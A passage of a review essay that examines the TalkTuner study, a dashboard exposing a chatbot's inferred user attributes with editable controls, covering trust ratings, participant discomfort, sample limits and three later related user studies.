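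In questionnaires after the plain chat and again after the full dashboard, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7. One was that they would like to use the chatbot in future, and the other was that they trusted the information it provided. Chen and colleagues report that participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat (p < 0.05). They don't report a significant change in the trust rating when they discuss the results, and they base their account of trust on the interviews, so the study doesn't show that a dashboard makes people trust a chatbot more.

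Average trust could change only slightly even if the dashboard affected people strongly, since it might raise trust among people it described correctly and lower it among those who found bias. The statement was also ambiguous, since "the system" could mean the chatbot's advice or the dashboard's readings. A participant might distrust the advice because she trusted the readings that exposed its bias.

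I also doubt that trust based on an accurate user model is the right kind of trust. A car salesman who correctly guesses a buyer's budget hasn't shown that his cars are any good. A chatbot may correctly infer that a user is poor and then wrongly tell her that there are no direct flights to Hawaii. If she trusts it more because its model of her is accurate, she will be less likely to check its answers.

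Participants gave their highest scores to wanting the features themselves, with averages of 6.11 out of 7 (SD 1.49) for wanting to see the user model in future and 6.00 (SD 1.05) for wanting to use the control buttons. People liked the dashboard, but these scores don't measure whether they benefited from it. CJR cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which people rated flattering chatbot answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again.

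### Why some people found it uncomfortable

Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One disliked the thought that "AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen". This objection doesn't depend on whether the guesses are right, so a more accurate probe wouldn't resolve it and might even make the feeling worse.

Six participants said that seeing the user model could be uncomfortable, particularly when it was wrong. One woman said she was a little offended by "how it feels to not be understood". The man who kept getting suggestions for dresses imagined a boy whose friends tease him for being like a girl, and who then finds that a chatbot agrees with them. Another participant said a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low".

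That last remark explains much of why Chen and colleagues think correction is harder on marginalized users. Someone whom the chatbot mistakes for a poorer person can correct it with one click on a higher status. A poor user whom it mistakes for a middle-class one also needs only one click, but she has to choose a label that other people may look down on and that she may spend a lot of effort hiding.

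The burden probably goes beyond embarrassment. People who don't fit the chatbot's expectations will need to correct it more often, judging by its readings for women. Correcting it may also get them less useful answers, since the answers for a user set to "lower" class left out car brands. Some people, such as non-binary users, can't correct it because the dashboard has no setting for them. Participants asked for one, and for a setting for ethnicity.

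The evidence for this comes from participants imagining how other people would feel. The study didn't record participants' class, but a group with this many doctorates is unlikely to include many people who left school early or worry about paying rent. The participants' remarks are plausible and worth testing with the people they were talking about.

Seven participants worried about what would happen to the inferences, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising. Others were unconcerned because the four attributes were so broad, or because they already expected chatbots to invade their privacy.

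Despite the discomfort, some participants preferred to see the user model. The woman who felt misunderstood said that if it was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Another pointed out that without the dashboard, users wouldn't know how much a chatbot had worked out about them. One found it reassuring that chatbots make assumptions as people do. These preferences were for a visible user model over a hidden one. Some of these participants might have preferred a chatbot that made no guesses about them, but the interviewer didn't ask about that option.

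### How far 19 people can take us

The study is much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. One person's Maldives trip shows that a pin can override an explicit request in Llama 2 Chat. Five of the 19 participants found the dashboard uncomfortable, but that isn't enough to estimate what share of the public would. The 19 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%.

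The bias in the sample matters more than its size. Students and researchers in technical fields are likely to enjoy toggling settings to see what changes. They may also be quicker to recognize that an answer is stereotyped or that a reading of 90% can be wrong. Older people, people with little schooling and people who have never used a chatbot might take the readings more literally, or ignore them.

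Everyone also used TalkTuner for a single session, when it was new to them. Curiosity fades with time, and discomfort might too. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, is designed to catch reactions that take longer than a single session to develop. It has people talk to a chatbot over five days, then asks whether they regret what they shared and whether the chatbot's use of their information felt creepy.

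### Later studies of people's reactions

Three later studies are most relevant to these results. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed people what a language model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used activations to build a dashboard of the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let people steer a chatbot towards their tastes.

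| Study | People | What they saw | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 19 | Four inferred attributes, read from activations | All four attributes |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 18 | Inferences drawn from their past chats | Nothing |
| Karny and colleagues | 246 | Six traits of the chatbot, read from activations | Nothing |
| Bo and colleagues | 14 | The strength of one preference, such as budget or luxury | That preference |

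None of the three later studies tested controls over a demographic attribute that the chatbot had inferred, so they can support or weaken particular findings from the TalkTuner study but don't replicate it.

### Inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that extracts facts from the messages in a person's exported ChatGPT history and uses a language model to draw inferences from them. If someone asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still finish some work that night, the model might infer that she feels pressure to work while ill. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive. Together, these made 215 inferences for participants to rate.

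On average, people rated "interested" 4.33 out of 5, "upset" 1.67, and their comfort with the inferences about 4. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. That share is far higher than in the TalkTuner study, but the two aren't comparable because each person here rated about a dozen personal claims one by one, half of them chosen for being sensitive, while TalkTuner's participants saw four broad categories.

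The accuracy results fit the TalkTuner interviews well. Wrong inferences were about five times as likely as right ones to make people uncomfortable. People were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate (9%) and with at least 22 of the other 49 (45%). Some errors arose because the tool took pasted text, in one case a detail from a job description, as describing the user.

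Some people objected even to accurate inferences, as TalkTuner's participants had also suggested. One person accepted an inference about how she planned things but couldn't see how it would be useful to the chatbot. Another was uneasy about an accurate inference involving gender identity and legal records, given the political climate.

Surprise mattered as well as intrusiveness.

| How people rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort, from 1 to 5 |
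|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

This may be good news for dashboards, because a reading that is always on the screen should stop being surprising, even if it remains intrusive. But the table compares different inferences at one moment, so it can't show that a person grows comfortable with the same inference over time.

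Monteiro and colleagues also asked who should be allowed to use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Three of TalkTuner's participants worried about targeted advertising, and these ratings suggest that the worry is common, at least among people who use chatbots a lot. One participant, however, found advertising less intrusive than a chatbot "changing how it talks to you". TalkTuner's edits also change how the chatbot talks, but the user chooses the change.

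People wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences, but they were often content to restrict who could use accurate ones. TalkTuner's pins address only wrong inferences. Some participants also wanted inferences to expire. For example, a student who had once asked for ideas about acting for a business class didn't want the chatbot to treat acting as a lasting interest.

A correction also has to last. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, describes a user whose chatbot accepted a correction immediately, but "later it would forget again". A pin should last longer, but nobody in the TalkTuner study used one long enough to test this.

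In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the inferences came from a separate tool, not from ChatGPT's activations. Participants were therefore reacting to what a chatbot could infer about them, and it is unknown whether ChatGPT had drawn the same conclusions.

### A dashboard for the chatbot's own traits

Karny and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than the TalkTuner study and, unlike that study, assigned people to interfaces at random. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes, without a dashboard, with a bot based on Llama 3.1 8B. They then chatted for another ten minutes with no dashboard, a fixed chart of the chatbot's traits, or a chart that updated after each message. The traits included empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers compared the ratings with scores read from its activations.

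People with a chart came closer to the scores than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updating chart helped more than the fixed one. Trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale among people without a chart and didn't rise among those with one. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts kept people from becoming overconfident. A direct comparison of the two changes would be stronger evidence, but like the TalkTuner interviews, this result suggests that showing people more of what goes on inside a chatbot doesn't simply make them trust it more.

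*Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study, found the opposite. People designing their own chatbots saw a similar chart, and it significantly increased their trust without changing how they designed them. They were judging something they had made, which may explain the difference. The result also suggests that a dashboard can reassure people without affecting what they do.

There is also a problem with how Karny and colleagues measured success. They counted people as more accurate when their ratings were closer to the scores used to make the chart, so people could do better partly by remembering the chart, though judging a whole conversation did take more than copying one reading. The measure mattered for one participant, who asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the chart and thought the chatbot was "very kind and empathetic". The researchers counted this participant's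 rating as a large error because the activation-based scores had been unempathetic on every turn.

The score could equally have been wrong. If every reply reads as kind, it's unclear what a user would gain from learning that the activations lean the other way. The researchers had found that the scores closely matched instructions telling the model how empathetic to be, but that doesn't show that the scores track how ordinary replies come across.

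### Controls for taste

Bo and colleagues came closest to testing TalkTuner's controls. Their chatbot ran on Gemma 2 9B and helped people choose gifts, vacations, restaurants and recipes. Participants could steer its answers on one scale per task, such as budget to luxury. They tried three ways to do this: moving a slider, choosing between pairs of sample answers before the chat, and letting the chatbot adjust the setting based on their replies. They also used a plain chat in which they could only type what they wanted.

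None of the steered versions significantly improved on the plain chat in satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using the chatbot again. This is a reason for caution about the preference of five TalkTuner participants for the controls over typing. They were comparing a button with the effort of writing a long prompt, and didn't do the same task both ways.

With 14 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Every participant gave their highest rating for likely future use to one of the steered versions. If they had picked among the four versions at random, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Six favoured the slider, five the version that adjusted itself and three the one with sample answers. Some wanted to control the setting, and others were glad not to think about it. TalkTuner only offers manual control, so it may suit some users much better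 than others.

The self-adjusting version displayed what it had learned, for example "40% budget". One participant said they felt judged when the chatbot assumed a preference they hadn't intended, and others wanted to be able to edit the setting. These guesses were only about taste in gifts or restaurants, so some of the discomfort with TalkTuner may come from a machine guessing wrongly at all, not just from the sensitivity of gender or class.

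The version with sample answers could also get users' preferences wrong, even though the setting seemed to come from them. One person's choices led it to set a strong preference for budget options, which wasn't what they wanted. They had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts, which the setting was supposed to make unnecessary.
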